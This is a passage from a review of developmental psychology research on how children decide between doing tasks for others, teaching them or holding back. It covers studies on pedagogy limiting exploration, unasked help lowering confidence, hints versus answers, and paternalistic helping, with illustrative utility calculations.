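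Most of these children avoided the hard game when the test would be easy, so they were not choosing it simply because they liked a challenge. But the experimenter had told those playing the picture game which game they were "not very good" at, which may have encouraged them to choose it when they had no other basis for deciding. Children also had only one test to prepare for, so the study shows that they consider whether they will need a skill, but not whether they consider how often they will need it.

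### Do children see when effort is worth it for someone else?

A helper has to make this judgment about another person. In *Hard choices*, Liu, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked four- and five-year-olds to pick a maze for a character called Bob. The hard maze had wrong turns and dead ends, and the easy one was the same maze with the wrong turns blocked off. When Bob wanted to reach the swings or a slide on the far side, children usually picked the easy maze. When he wanted to practise solving mazes, another group of children showed no preference.

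The difference between the two groups was large and reliable, so Bob's goal clearly mattered. But the children who heard about practice split evenly instead of favouring the hard maze, and confused children would have done the same. Only 19 of those 32 children could give a reasonable definition of "practice" before the experimenter explained it. The study therefore shows that preschoolers stop sparing someone effort when he wants to learn, but not that they think the effort will do him good.

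Another experiment kept the walking distance the same and varied only whether Bob had to choose a route. One room had a single hallway out, and the other had several, all leading straight out. Children sent him to the room with one hallway. Liu and colleagues conclude that children see having to make a decision as a burden. If so, children could understand why someone might want direct help with a puzzle that takes no physical effort.

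Slightly older children expect adults to give a learner harder tasks when the goal is improvement. Carrillo, Asaba and colleagues (2024), in *Young children reason about adults' achievement goals for them*, showed 40 five- and six-year-olds an adult choosing among tracings of one, five and 21 lines for a child. Some adults wanted the child to make a perfect tracing, and others wanted the child to get better at tracing. The children predicted that the adults who wanted improvement would choose harder tracings. Another 40 children made the same prediction about what an adult would choose for them, and their predictions matched what they chose for themselves when given each goal.

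Adults who made the choice themselves fitted the task to the learner. To help a child improve, they mostly gave a five-year-old the medium tracing and a ten-year-old the hard one. Children's predictions depended mainly on what the adult wanted and much less on the learner's age. In the three-way calculation, this would mean recognizing the value of future skill but giving too little weight to the learner's chance of success. A helper who did this would leave people to struggle with tasks beyond them.

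An adult who sets a harder task is still doing something for the child, but when an adult holds back, the child sees only someone who could help and doesn't. According to Gopnik and colleagues, models of how children judge helpers have focused on whether someone advances another person's immediate goal. Such a model would classify a parent who steps back to let a child learn as unhelpful.

### What children think of effort and discovery

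A learner may not mind the effort of exploring, or may even enjoy it, and a helper needs some way to tell when this is so. Chu and Schulz found that when four- and five-year-olds saw someone act inefficiently, they inferred that the person was playing. A child who sees a friend solving a puzzle in a needlessly slow way might therefore realise that the friend doesn't want to be told the answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether children hold back help for this reason.

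Children also appear to believe that discovering things for themselves gives people an advantage, which the extra 4 in the calculation represents. At a museum in Berlin, 536 children aged three to eight watched videos of women learning to work a musical toy, then had to ask one of them for help with a toy of their own. In the first of three experiments, one woman worked the toy out by exploring it, another explored it without success until someone showed her, and a third only watched somebody else. All three women could make it play by the end.

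Children had no preference among the women when they needed help with the same toy. When they had a more complicated version that none of the women had seen, they preferred the one who had made the discovery herself. They again had no preference when the toy was completely different, so they seem to have expected her advantage to help only with similar problems. In the second experiment, the woman who explored turned down an offer of help. Only 46% of three-year-olds chose her for the more complicated toy, but 76% of seven-year-olds did.

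This supports the discovery bonus less than it first appears to. The woman who worked out the toy may have been good with toys all along, in which case her discovery revealed an existing ability. The calculation, however, depends on a discovery leaving a person more capable than a lesson would have. A child could ask the discoverer for help and still see no reason to let a friend struggle.

### An experiment with all three options

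None of these studies asked children to choose between doing a task for a learner, teaching the learner and stepping back. The children chose what to practise, which maze or tracing suited someone, or whom to ask for help.

An experiment could give children that choice. A child first learns to open a box with a difficult latch, then watches a friend on a video call fail to open an identical one. The child then presses one of three buttons. The first makes a machine open the friend's box, the second plays the friend a lesson, and the third leaves the friend to keep trying. All three buttons take the same effort to press, so children who choose the third aren't doing so to save themselves trouble.

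The experimenter tells one group that the friend will never see such a box again, and another that the friend will have to open one alone on each of the next five days. A third group hears that the friend will face five boxes with new latches. These children have seen that people who worked out the first latch themselves did much better with new ones than people who were shown how to open it. A coin toss decided who was shown, so that the children wouldn't attribute the difference to talent.

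With the numbers above (and no cost to the helper and a sensitivity of 0.2), the softmax rule predicts that 63% of the first group will open the box and 94% of the second will choose the lesson. If the third group thinks discovery adds 8 to each later encounter, 86% should let the friend keep trying. The percentages depend on invented numbers, but the most common choice should change from group to group. Children who care only about getting the box open today would always open it themselves, and those who think teaching is always good would always choose the lesson.

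The researchers should also ask each child how often the friend will need to open a box and whether the friend could manage alone. A child who chose the machine for a friend with five boxes to open might have forgotten the other boxes, or might have remembered them and not thought they mattered. Only the second case would be evidence against the model.

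## What does help cost the person who receives it?

In the three-way calculation, the only downside of help for the learner is the time and effort it takes. But learners also draw conclusions from the way someone helps them, and those conclusions can outlast the task. A child may decide after a lesson that there is nothing left to find out, or after help nobody asked for that they are bad at the task.

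### When a lesson ends the search

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 four- and five-year-olds a toy made of coloured pipes. The toy squeaked when someone pulled out a yellow tube. It also had a hidden button that switched on a light, a pad that played notes, and tubes with mirrors inside that showed a reversed reflection.

An adult gave one group a full lesson. She said she would show them how her toy worked and made it squeak twice. A second group had the same lesson, but the adult stopped right afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group, she pretended she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. She didn't show the last group the squeak. The adult then invited every child to figure out how the toy worked and left them to play.

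| Average per child | Full lesson | Interrupted lesson | Squeak by accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing | 119 s | 180 s | 133 s | 206 s |
| Different actions tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Share of that time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The children who had the full lesson explored least on every measure. The researchers compared them with the other groups combined, so the result doesn't establish a difference from each group separately. Their playing time was close to that of the children who saw the accident. They tried fewer actions even in the first minute, so shorter play can't fully explain why they explored less.

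Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result as a sensible inference. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy also lights up. An accidental squeak is equally likely whether or not there is a light, so the estimate stays at 50%. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show only the squeak if that were its only function. If the toy also had a light, she might leave it out only one time in five. By Bayes' rule, a child who sees only the squeak in a lesson should lower the estimate to 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or about 17%. An interruption weakens this inference, because the teacher might have been about to show the light.

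In the full model, the teacher chooses whatever will most increase the learner's belief in the truth, and the learner assumes that she does this. Because each one's reasoning depends on the other's, the researchers start with what someone would conclude without a teacher and strengthen that conclusion in steps.

The inference affects whether exploring seems worthwhile. If finding a light is worth 5 and the effort of searching subtracts 1.5, the child who saw the accident has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 = 1 from searching. For the child who had the lesson, it is about −0.7, so that child should stop.

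A helper can use the same numbers to decide whether a short lesson is enough. If the toy also lights up, the learner loses 3.5 when the lesson ends with the squeak, which is the value of the light minus the effort of finding it. If the toy only squeaks, the short lesson saves the learner 1.5 in pointless searching. The helper should stop at the squeak only if they think there is less than a 30% chance that the toy does anything else. Otherwise, they should show the rest or say that they haven't shown everything. A general invitation to explore may not be enough, because all the children in the experiment were invited to explore.

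Children who overhear a lesson can also explore less. In a second experiment with 64 preschoolers, children who were taught directly found an average of 0.50 functions out of the other three, and those who overheard the adult teach another child found 0.75. Children who overheard her teach their parent found 1.31, and those who heard her say only that she liked making the toy squeak found 1.00. A teacher fits a lesson to the learner, so a child can assume that another child's lesson covers what they need too, but a parent's lesson may leave out things that adults already know. Bonawitz and colleagues cannot rule out that the children paid less attention when the adult taught a parent, although they learned about the squeak equally well.

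The demonstration seems to narrow children's exploration more than the teacher's presence does. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found that the usual signals of teaching did not limit preschoolers' later exploration if the children discovered for themselves how a toy worked. This fits the Bayesian explanation, because children can't infer anything from what a teacher left out if the teacher didn't choose what to show. The narrowing may also depend on the setting, since an online version of the toy experiment did not produce the expected difference.

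Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners investigate before teaching them. This order did well in the three-way comparison, and it lets learners find things the helper doesn't know about.

### When help lowers confidence

*Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) reports three experiments on unrequested help, with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine. Each child picked the missing piece for six patterns on a laptop. The computer showed every child a score of three right and three wrong, whatever their real score. The children were also told that some children needed help with the test and others did not, and that a researcher would look at their answers and decide whether they needed it.

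After 30 seconds, each child was told that they needed the correct answer, a hint or no help, but the choice was random. Children told they needed the answer then heard which piece completed a seventh pattern, and those told they needed a hint heard that each shape occurred three times. All the children then answered questions about themselves and the puzzles, mostly on a six-point scale.

The table compares the children who got help with those who didn't. An asterisk marks a statistically reliable difference.

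| Difference from no help, in points | Study 1: 251 children, museum | Study 2: 194 children, online | Study 3: 174 children, museum | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt ability at the task, after an answer | −0.59* | +0.05 | −0.28 | −0.32* |
| Felt ability at the task, after a hint | −0.42* | −0.12 | −0.23 | −0.29* |
| Liking the task, after an answer | −0.32* | 0.00 | −0.39* | −0.24* |
| Liking the task, after a hint | +0.11 | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

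In Study 1, getting the answer lowered children's view of their ability by about half a standard deviation, though the overall drop was closer to a third. Hints lowered children's confidence about as much as answers did, but only answers reliably made them like the task less. In Studies 2 and 3, children also reported disliking getting an answer more than getting a hint.

Study 3 found a larger effect on the difficulty of the puzzles children chose next. They could choose an easy or a hard version of each of four more puzzles, knowing that the hard ones would bring more mistakes but teach them more. Children who had received an answer chose 0.78 fewer hard puzzles than those who had received no help, and children who had received a hint chose 0.73 fewer. These differences are substantial, since the average for all the children was 1.8. But help made no reliable difference to how long they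 kept trying an impossible puzzle.

Study 2 used the same two tests and found no reliable difference on either. Sierksma and Brummelman think children may have been distracted at home during the pandemic, or self-conscious about seeing themselves on camera. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also had not planned the combined analysis. The evidence that unasked help discourages children therefore comes mainly from children tested at one museum.

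Children in the comparison group heard that a researcher had looked at their answers and decided that they needed no help, which sounds like praise. Some of the gap may come from a boost to their confidence rather than from harm to the others. A fourth group that moved on to the seventh puzzle without hearing anything would show how much.

A judgment about whether a child needs help could raise or lower the child's confidence, as a Bayesian example shows. Suppose a child thinks they are equally likely to be good or bad at these puzzles, and expects the researcher to offer help to 80% of the children who are bad at them and 30% of those who are good. An offer of help should then lower the child's confidence that they are good from 50% to 27%, while hearing that they need no help should raise it to 78%.

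Suppose that someone good at the puzzles solves a hard one 70% of the time and someone bad at them 20% of the time. A child who was helped should then expect to solve a hard puzzle 34% of the time, a child who was told they need no help 59%, and a child who heard nothing 45%. If a hard puzzle is worth 10 when solved and an easy one is worth a certain 4, the child who was helped should choose the easy puzzle and the other two should choose the hard one, even though all three have the same skill.

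The three-way calculation can include this cost by lowering the value of each later encounter. Suppose unasked help lowers it by 2, whether the helper does the task or teaches it. The value of direct help then falls from 9 + 2n to 9, and that of instruction from 2 + 7.4n to 2 + 5.4n. Instruction still overtakes direct help after about 1.3 encounters, because both fall by the same amount. But holding back is still worth 5.6n, which now makes it the best option when there are more than ten encounters. If all unasked help lowers confidence equally, that is a reason to hold back, but not a reason to prefer one kind of help over the other.

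Lessons may do less harm than this example assumes. In an American experiment by Leonard and colleagues (2021), an adult either took over four- and five-year-olds' puzzles or taught them how to do them. The children whose puzzles were taken over later gave up sooner on a box that would not open than the children who were taught. Sierksma and Brummelman gave a single hint through a computer, a much more limited kind of teaching. Nobody knows how long the loss of confidence lasts, and a drop that fades by the next day should not be counted as a harm in every later encounter.

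Some children also misreported the help they had received. Across the three studies, 26% of those who had been given the answer said they had received a hint or no help. Misreporting was less common among children who had received a hint (12%) or no help (5%). Only one child who had received a hint claimed to have been given the answer. Forgetfulness would probably have produced more errors of that kind, so Sierksma and Brummelman suspect the children were hiding the help out of shame. But they did not measure shame, and a child who had already spotted the right piece might honestly have felt they had solved the puzzle alone.

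### What other people conclude

Anyone watching can make the same inference about the learner's ability. In *When Helping Hurts* (2020), Sierksma and Shutts showed children aged four to six cartoons of two groups working on a hard puzzle, a word game or an art project. An expert told one group that they seemed to need help, and went over to help them. She told the other group that they didn't, and went over to watch.

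Of the 89 children in the first experiment, 44 judged which group was smarter and 45 judged which was nicer. Most of those who judged intelligence thought the group that got no help was smarter. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the group without help and −1 means always choosing the group with help, they averaged 0.52. The children who judged niceness averaged −0.02, so getting help did not give the helped group a bad reputation in general.

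The researchers then tested whether children would extend this judgment to new members of each group, identified by shirt colour. When 72 children were allowed to say that the two newcomers were equally smart, this was their most common answer, and they showed no reliable preference on average. When another 55 children had to choose one, they picked the newcomer from the group that had received no help 69% of the time. The children seem to have slightly suspected that the newcomer from the helped group was less smart, but didn't say so unless they had to choose.

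These results are harder to interpret because the expert said aloud who needed help. Children could have judged the groups from her opinion without considering the help itself. The test would be clearer if the expert silently helped one group and watched the other.

Help can also be evidence that a task is hard. Conine-Nakano, Marie-Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Young children use offers of help to infer relative task difficulty*, found that 36 children aged four to six thought a student who was offered help was less competent than one who was not. In a second study, 45 children tended to rate a task as harder if a student had received help with it. Conversely, toddlers in the hill experiments seemed to infer a need for help from weakness or difficulty.

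The two explanations compete, because a learner who needs help with a very hard task may still be very able. A helper could therefore protect a learner's confidence by making clear that the task is hard for everyone. The computer in the Dutch experiments did nearly the opposite when it said that some children needed help and others didn't. This may be why, across the three studies, children who got help thought less of their own ability but did not reliably rate the puzzles as harder.

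In the helper's formula, loss of reputation is a cost to the learner that grows with the number of people watching and with how much the learner cares about their opinion. Helping privately removes this cost, but the learner can still conclude that they lack ability. Helping everyone equally avoids both problems, because an offer made to everyone gives no information about any one person. However, it wastes the helper's time on people who could have managed alone.

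### When promised help does not come

Holding back avoids the drawbacks of help, but it can teach the learner not to expect any. Shannon, Conine-Nakano and colleagues (2024) tested how four- to six-year-olds respond to broken promises in *Young children strategically adapt to unreliable social partners*. An adult gave each child a jar of colourful crayons, said the child could ring a bell for help, and left the room. The jar was glued shut. For half the children, the adult came back, secretly swapped the jar for one that would open, and opened it. She told the others that she had been too busy to come and that a friend now needed the crayons back, and gave them a single brown crayon. The same thing then happened with a bag of paint pens.

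The child then chose between two puzzles. The adult said that the easy one would earn one sticker and most children could do it alone, while the hard one would earn five but most children needed help with it. She again promised to come if the child rang the bell.

In the second experiment, with 60 children, the puzzles were hidden in boxes so that children could not judge the difficulty for themselves. Of the 30 children whom the adult had helped, 19 chose the hard puzzle, compared with 10 of the 30 whom she had let down. The first experiment was less conclusive. It involved another 60 children, who could see the puzzles, and 22 of the 30 who got help chose the hard one. The paper gives 16 of 30 for the other group, but its odds ratio of 3.14 fits 14 of 30, so 16 may be the number who chose the easy puzzle.

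Shannon and colleagues calculated Bayes factors of 2.18 for the first experiment and 3.5 for the second, both weak evidence that broken promises affected the choice. An unplanned analysis combining the two experiments gave a factor of about 26.

They argue that avoiding the hard puzzle was a reasonable choice for children who did not expect help. Suppose two children each start as if they had already seen one kept promise and one broken one, as the parents in the dressing model did with success and failure. The first child then sees two kept promises and puts the chance of getting help at 3/4. The second sees two broken ones and puts it at 1/4. If each can solve the hard puzzle 90% of the time with help and 10% without, the first should expect to succeed 70% of the time and the second 30%. If the effort of trying is equivalent to losing 1 sticker, the hard puzzle is worth 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5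 stickers to the first child and 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 to the second. The easy puzzle is worth 1, so only the first child should try the hard one.

The choice depends on how much effort the attempt takes. If it took none, the hard puzzle would be worth 1.5 stickers even to a child whom the adult had let down twice, and that child should still choose it. So some of the children may have been avoiding a long struggle as well as the risk of ending up with nothing.

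Broken promises could also have affected the children's choice of puzzle in other ways. The children who got no help had lost the good crayons twice, and may have been too disappointed to want a challenge or doubted that the adult would hand over the stickers. Having a different adult offer help with the puzzle could separate these explanations. Children who had learned only that the first adult was unreliable should then go back to choosing the hard puzzle.

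A longer version of the work, *Young children strategically adapt to unreliable social partners* (2026), covers four studies with 244 children. It reports that the reliability of past help also affected how children sought help and explored a new toy. The harm from a broken promise can therefore extend to unrelated tasks.

A helper who says openly that they will let the learner try alone has not broken a promise. These experiments don't show that holding back in this way would make children avoid hard tasks. They do suggest that a helper who plans to hold back should say so beforehand, because a learner who is counting on help may choose a task they cannot manage without it.

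### Do children foresee these costs?

Children can take these drawbacks into account only if they know about them. By age five or six, they understand part of the problem with incomplete lessons, as their answers about Elmo and the 20-button toy showed.

Parece, Ullman and Schulz, in *Intuitions about prosocial backfiring* (2025), asked whether children also expect help to offend. They told stories about a child struggling with a task, such as kicking a football, to 60 children aged four to seven. The struggling child was an expert who practised every day in half the stories and a beginner in the rest. The participants rated how upset this child would be if another child helped without being asked, from 0 ("not upset") to 3 ("very upset").

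Six- and seven-year-olds expected the experts to be more upset than the beginners, with average ratings of 0.9 and 0.5. Four- and five-year-olds gave ratings of 1.5 and 1.3, which were not reliably different. But the younger children often thought the beginner was just as good at the task as the helper. When Parece and colleagues used the children's own judgments of who was more competent, both age groups expected more competent people to be more upset. The result for the younger group needs caution because the researchers excluded 13 other children in that group who failed the practice questions. The scale also didn't let children say that someone would be pleased to get help.

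The older children's low ratings suggest that they considered unasked help a minor annoyance. The researchers did not ask whether the person would lose confidence or avoid hard tasks afterwards, and help may annoy some people but have these later effects on others. In the earlier example, an offer of help lowered an unsure child's confidence from 50% to 27%, but the same offer would lower the confidence of a child who was 95% sure of being good at the puzzles only to 88%. An expert may be offended by help and carry on as before, while a beginner may accept it gratefully and then choose the easier puzzle. A child who judges by how upset someone looks would therefore avoid helping the expert but miss the harm to the beginner.

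## Do children give people what they ask for or what helps them learn?

A beginner who is stuck may be most grateful for the answer, even though a hint might teach them more and help them next time. The learner's expected utility in the helper's formula includes both immediate satisfaction and later benefit, so a helper who cares about the learner has to weigh one against the other.

Children recognise early that some help teaches more than other help. *Mastery‐Oriented or Outcome‐Oriented Help?* (Sierksma and Poorthuis, 2025) describes an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds picked a helper for a puppet that wanted to learn a task, such as pouring water into a cup. They more often picked someone who showed the puppet how to do the task than someone who did it for the puppet. However, children may not give the help that teaches more, even when they know which help that is.

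### Hints for strong peers, answers for weak ones

Sierksma (2023), in *Children perpetuate competence-based inequality when they help peers*, reports three experiments with children in the Netherlands. In the first, 253 children aged six to nine watched cartoons in which an adult gave one group a hint and another group the correct answer. About half the children judged which group would learn more, and they mostly picked the group with the hint. The rest judged which group was smarter. The older children in this half also picked the group with the hint, but the youngest, at around six, thought the two groups were equally smart.

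In the second experiment, 80 children aged seven to nine each acted as quizmaster for two fictional peers shown on a screen. The child overheard an adult tell one peer that the last quiz had gone well, and tell the other that it had been hard and that they had got few answers right. Each peer then asked for help five times, and each time the child pressed a button to send either a hint or the answer. Sierksma had explained that hints teach someone how to solve the puzzles and that answers let them carry on with the quiz. She had also said that the puzzles were all alike and that nobody could ask for help in the second round, so the children knew that the peers would later have to solve similar puzzles without help.

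Afterwards, 91% of the children said that people learn more from a hint, and 72% said that an answer makes people happier. At least three in five therefore believed both, and for them pleasing a peer conflicted with teaching. The children mostly chose to teach, sending hints 68.4% of the time, but they sent fewer hints to the peer who had struggled. The coefficients of Sierksma's statistical model imply hint rates of about 76% for the strong peer and 61% for the weak one.

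The third experiment repeated this with a mathematics quiz and 41 children, who heard that the first round was for practice. They sent hints 62% of the time, and again sent fewer to the weak peer. Sierksma's (2024) account for young readers, *Can Helping Someone Ever Be a Bad Thing?*, gives rates of 71.2% for the strong peer and 52.7% for the weak one. She does not name the experiment, but the two rates average 62%, which matches the mathematics quiz.

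Children thought the two peers equally nice, so liking one more than the other does not explain the difference. They also thought the weak peer could do well with practice. When Sierksma asked how well that peer would do after a long time at a school that often practised such puzzles, the average answer in the puzzle quiz was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The wish to please people had some influence on the help children gave. In the puzzle quiz, children who expected hints to make people happier sent more hints to both peers alike. Children's beliefs about which kind of help teaches more had no detectable effect, but nine in ten held the same belief, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect.

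### A bias or a sensible guess

Sierksma concludes that children keep weaker peers behind by giving them less opportunity to practise. In *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood*, Sierksma and Shutts (2025) describe a possible cycle in which children give more help to members of groups they think are less smart, and seeing a group get more help may then strengthen the stereotype.

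But a helper with no bias at all might also send more answers to the weak peer, out of doubt that this peer could use a hint. In an article for BOLD, Sierksma herself points out that a hint signals confidence in the person who gets it. Suppose that solving the current puzzle is worth 4 to a peer, and that knowing the method is worth another 4 in the second round. An answer always gets the peer past the current puzzle but teaches nothing. A hint achieves both things if the peer can use it and neither if they can't:

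value of an answer = 4

value of a hint = chance of using it × (4 + 4)

The hint is better than the answer only if the peer has more than a 50% chance of using it. If the strong peer has an 80% chance, a hint is worth 6.4 to them, and the helper should send one. If the weak peer has a 40% chance, a hint is worth 3.2, and the helper should send the answer. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a helper who wants the best for both peers can still treat them differently.

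However, the strong peer may already know the method, so the weak peer probably has more to gain from learning it. If knowing it is worth 8 to the weak peer in the second round, a hint is worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so the helper should send the hint instead of the answer. The answer would be better only if the weak peer had less than a one-in-three chance of using the hint.

We can't tell from the children's choices whether they had such doubts. A helper might think the weak peer is just as likely as the strong one to use a hint, but give no weight to how the weak peer does in the second round. For this helper, a hint to the weak peer is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, the same as for the helper who doubted the peer, so both will send the answer. Ignoring the second round isn't necessarily unkind. Sierksma suggests that children may have felt sorry for the weak peer and wanted to make the quiz easier.

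To separate these explanations, researchers would first need to ask each child how likely each peer is to solve a puzzle after a hint. They could also tell some children that the weak peer did badly last time but solved most puzzles when given a hint. These children should send the weak peer at least as many hints as the strong one if doubts about hints explain the difference, but keep sending answers if they are neglecting the weak peer's future. A longer second round would also help, because it makes hints more valuable only to a helper who takes that round into account.

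The guess that struggling peers learn less from hints is sensible but could be wrong, and a helper who always gives them answers will never find out. Researchers could test it with real peers. If those who struggle learn as much from hints as others do, giving them answers deprives them of practice for no good reason.

Sierksma's quizzes also did not let children compromise by giving a hint first and the answer only if the hint failed. With the original numbers, this compromise is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 to the weak peer, compared with 4 for an immediate answer, so it is the better plan unless the delay and frustration of a failed attempt reduce its value by more than 1.6 on average. The quizzes may also have exaggerated the difference in how children help strong and weak peers, because each child helped one of each side by side. Sierksma notes that a child with only one peer to help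 might pay less attention to how good that peer is.

### Hard puzzles and ethnic group

Sierksma and Poorthuis varied the puzzle's difficulty instead of the peer's ability. Across three experiments, 532 children aged seven to twelve chose whether to give hints or answers to a series of peers working on word puzzles. The researchers told the children that some puzzles were easy and some difficult, but that they were all somewhat similar, so a hint for one would help with others. The table compares the children's choices with those in the two quizzes.

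| Experiment | Hints in the easier case | Hints in the harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle quiz, 80 children | Strong peer: 76% | Weak peer: 61% |
| Mathematics quiz, 41 children | Strong peer: 71% | Weak peer: 53% |
| Word puzzles, 169 children | Easy puzzle: 88% | Hard puzzle: 42% |
| Word puzzles, 181 children | Easy puzzle: 86% | Hard puzzle: 39% |
| Word puzzles, 182 children | Easy puzzle: 87% | Hard puzzle: 39% |

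The puzzle's difficulty mattered much more than the peer's ability had. A low opinion of particular peers can't explain this, because the same children helped with both kinds of puzzle and knew nothing about how able anyone was. Sierksma and Poorthuis think children were unsure whether a hint would be enough for a hard puzzle, which makes the same doubt a more plausible explanation of the quiz results. Pity is still a possible explanation, since a child might feel sorrier for someone with a hard puzzle.

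About nine in ten of the children also said they would want a hint themselves on an easy puzzle, but only about half said so for a hard one. Those who wanted hints gave more of them. Many of the children who sent answers were therefore treating others as they would like to be treated. Their preferences don't show whether they doubted they could use a hint or just wanted to finish.

The researchers had expected children to give fewer hints on hard puzzles to peers from marginalised ethnic groups. The first two experiments with word puzzles compared White and Black peers, and the third compared White and Middle-Eastern peers. Ethnic group made no reliable difference overall in any of them. In the first two experiments combined, the 306 native Dutch children gave Black peers slightly fewer hints on hard puzzles than they gave White peers, but this effect was less than a tenth as large as the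 effect of difficulty. In each of these two experiments, the effect appeared only among children who felt especially positive about Black peers.

In the third experiment, children rated Middle-Eastern children as less smart than White children, and liked them less, but sent them about as many hints. This seems to count against the idea that children withhold hints from people they think less able. The test is weak, though, because the ratings differed only a little (3.4 and 3.7 out of 5) and the children rated photographs, not the peers they had helped. Sierksma and Poorthuis suspect that warm feelings towards a group may go with pity, and that pity leads children to give answers instead of hints. This explanation needs a direct test, because they had not planned these analyses of attitudes and the pattern differed between the first two experiments.

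### Correcting the means

The peers in these experiments did not ask for one kind of help over the other. When someone asks for a particular thing, a helper may have to refuse the request to be useful. In *When kids know better* (2013), Alia Martin and Kristina Olson studied how three-year-olds respond to such requests. According to Nicholson's *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*, the 58 children first examined objects that did or didn't work, such as a marker with ink and a dried-up one.

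An adult then asked for one of the objects, such as a cup to pour water into. According to the BPS Research Digest (2013), the 19 children in the first study handed over the requested object 97.4% of the time when it worked but only 31.6% of the time when it did not. If the cup had a hole, they usually gave the adult an intact one and often explained why.

They were not just reluctant to hand over broken things. Other three-year-olds gave the adult whatever she asked for when she wanted to throw it away. They also gave her the cup with the hole when she wanted to cut a circle out of play dough, because the hole didn't affect the cutting. Some children warned her, without being asked, when she was about to use an object that would not work.

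The children went against the request the woman made without knowing about the hole, but they still acted on her wish for water in a cup. In the helper's formula, they left her reward unchanged and corrected her mistake about which cup would bring it. Younger children did something similar with the musical toy, although the woman with the toy never asked for the wrong button.

### Overruling the goal

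A helper can also refuse a request because they think the goal itself is bad for the person. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (Martin, Lin and Olson, 2016) compares this with refusing a request in order to serve the person's goal. If a friend asks for a lighter you know is broken, you can hand over another one so they can still light their candle. If a child asks for a working lighter to play with, you might offer a toy instead, which denies them what they wanted. Both are paternalism, which means overriding someone's request for their own good, but replacing the broken lighter is a much milder form.

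Martin and colleagues tested whether five-year-olds would go beyond the milder form. Each child saw a boy called Benjamin (or a girl called Simone) on a screen and believed he was in another room or at another school. Benjamin said he wanted chocolate. His mother then reminded him that chocolate always made him sick, and he agreed. In a comparison group, she mentioned only that he had been sick the week before. The child could then send him either the chocolate or another snack.

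| Snacks to choose from | Sent chocolate when it made him sick | Sent chocolate in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate or fruit snacks | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Chocolate or carrots | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Children overrode the request when they could send fruit snacks, but not when the alternative was carrots. When Benjamin asked for carrots, 15 of another 20 children sent them, so children were not simply sending what they liked best themselves.

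A utility calculation can produce this pattern. Suppose chocolate is worth 5 to Benjamin, fruit snacks 4 and carrots 1, and being sick subtracts 3. Chocolate that makes him sick is then worth 2, which is less than fruit snacks but more than carrots. A helper who cares about him should send fruit snacks if they can, and otherwise let him have the chocolate.

The exact rates are harder to explain. When the alternative was fruit snacks, the number of children sending chocolate fell from 15 to 5. Under the softmax rule, a penalty for sickness large enough to cause that drop should have cut the number from 17 to about 8 when the alternative was carrots, but it fell only to 15. With 20 children in each group, the mismatch could be chance. Children may also have looked for another treat and sent the chocolate if there was none, rather than adding up gains and losses.

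The children's explanations don't make their motives clear. Of the 15 who sent fruit snacks instead of the harmful chocolate, only four mentioned that Benjamin might get sick. Martin and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid blame for making him ill, which would reward the helper rather than Benjamin.

Some refusals fall between correcting the means and overruling the goal. Victoria University of Wellington's *Little helpers* gives Martin's example of a friend who is trying to quit smoking but asks for a cigarette. Refusing denies what the friend wants now but serves a goal the friend has chosen. Benjamin, by contrast, agreed that chocolate made him sick but never said he wanted to avoid it.

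Martin and colleagues leave open whether the children acted on their own view of what was good for Benjamin or on a prediction of how he would feel later. If they were predicting his feelings, they were still serving his utility, only over a longer period. The difference would show if Benjamin said he would rather eat the chocolate and be sick than go without, because a child who still held it back would be putting their own judgment above his.

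The same distinction between means and goals applies to hints and answers. A classmate who asks for the answer to a homework question may want to do well in tomorrow's test, in which case a hint serves that goal better than the answer. But if the classmate already understands the topic and just wants to get home, giving a hint overrules their goal. Always refusing to give answers will therefore help some classmates and annoy others. The helper has to find out what the classmate is trying to do, because the request alone may not show it.

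### How children judge those who override a request

Yang and Liberman, in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping* (2025), asked 502 children aged three to twelve to predict what a helper would do. In their story, Alex asks Taylor for a cup without knowing it has a hole. When Alex wanted to drink water, 68% of children expected Taylor to give the intact cup instead, compared with only 42% when Alex wanted to keep a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do.

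In a second study, Alex always wanted water, but the two characters were classmates, friends or enemies. Children expected Taylor to override the request 60% of the time for a classmate and 58% for a friend, but only 38% for an enemy. They still rated giving the intact cup as more helpful in all three relationships, and older children did so more strongly. Children seem to understand that doing exactly what someone asks can be unhelpful. An observer should therefore not treat compliance as proof of a large caring weight, especially if the helper knows that the request will fail. Sierksma and Shutts mention a similar motive in adults, who sometimes give direct help to protect their own status instead of helping someone advance.

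The youngest children were less likely to predict that Taylor would override the request, even though three-year-olds override such requests themselves. With the kobo, by contrast, three-year-olds had been slightly better at judging help than at giving it. Yang and Liberman suggest that younger children may forget that Alex doesn't know about the hole, and so expect Taylor to hand over the cup that Alex seems to want. A child who is helping someone in person needs to know only that the cup leaks.

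Parents often have to block a child's goal without offering anything in its place. Tompkins and Powell, in *Early Evaluations of Caregivers Who Help and Hinder Safe and Dangerous Goals* (2025), told 80 four- and five-year-olds about babies who wanted to reach a basket of either toys or sharp tools. Each baby's mother either brought the baby closer to the basket or carried the baby away. The children rated the mother from 0 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good").

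| What the mother did | Age 4, at a museum | Age 4, online | Age 5, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the baby reach toys | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Took the baby away from toys | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Helped the baby reach sharp tools | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Took the baby away from sharp tools | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

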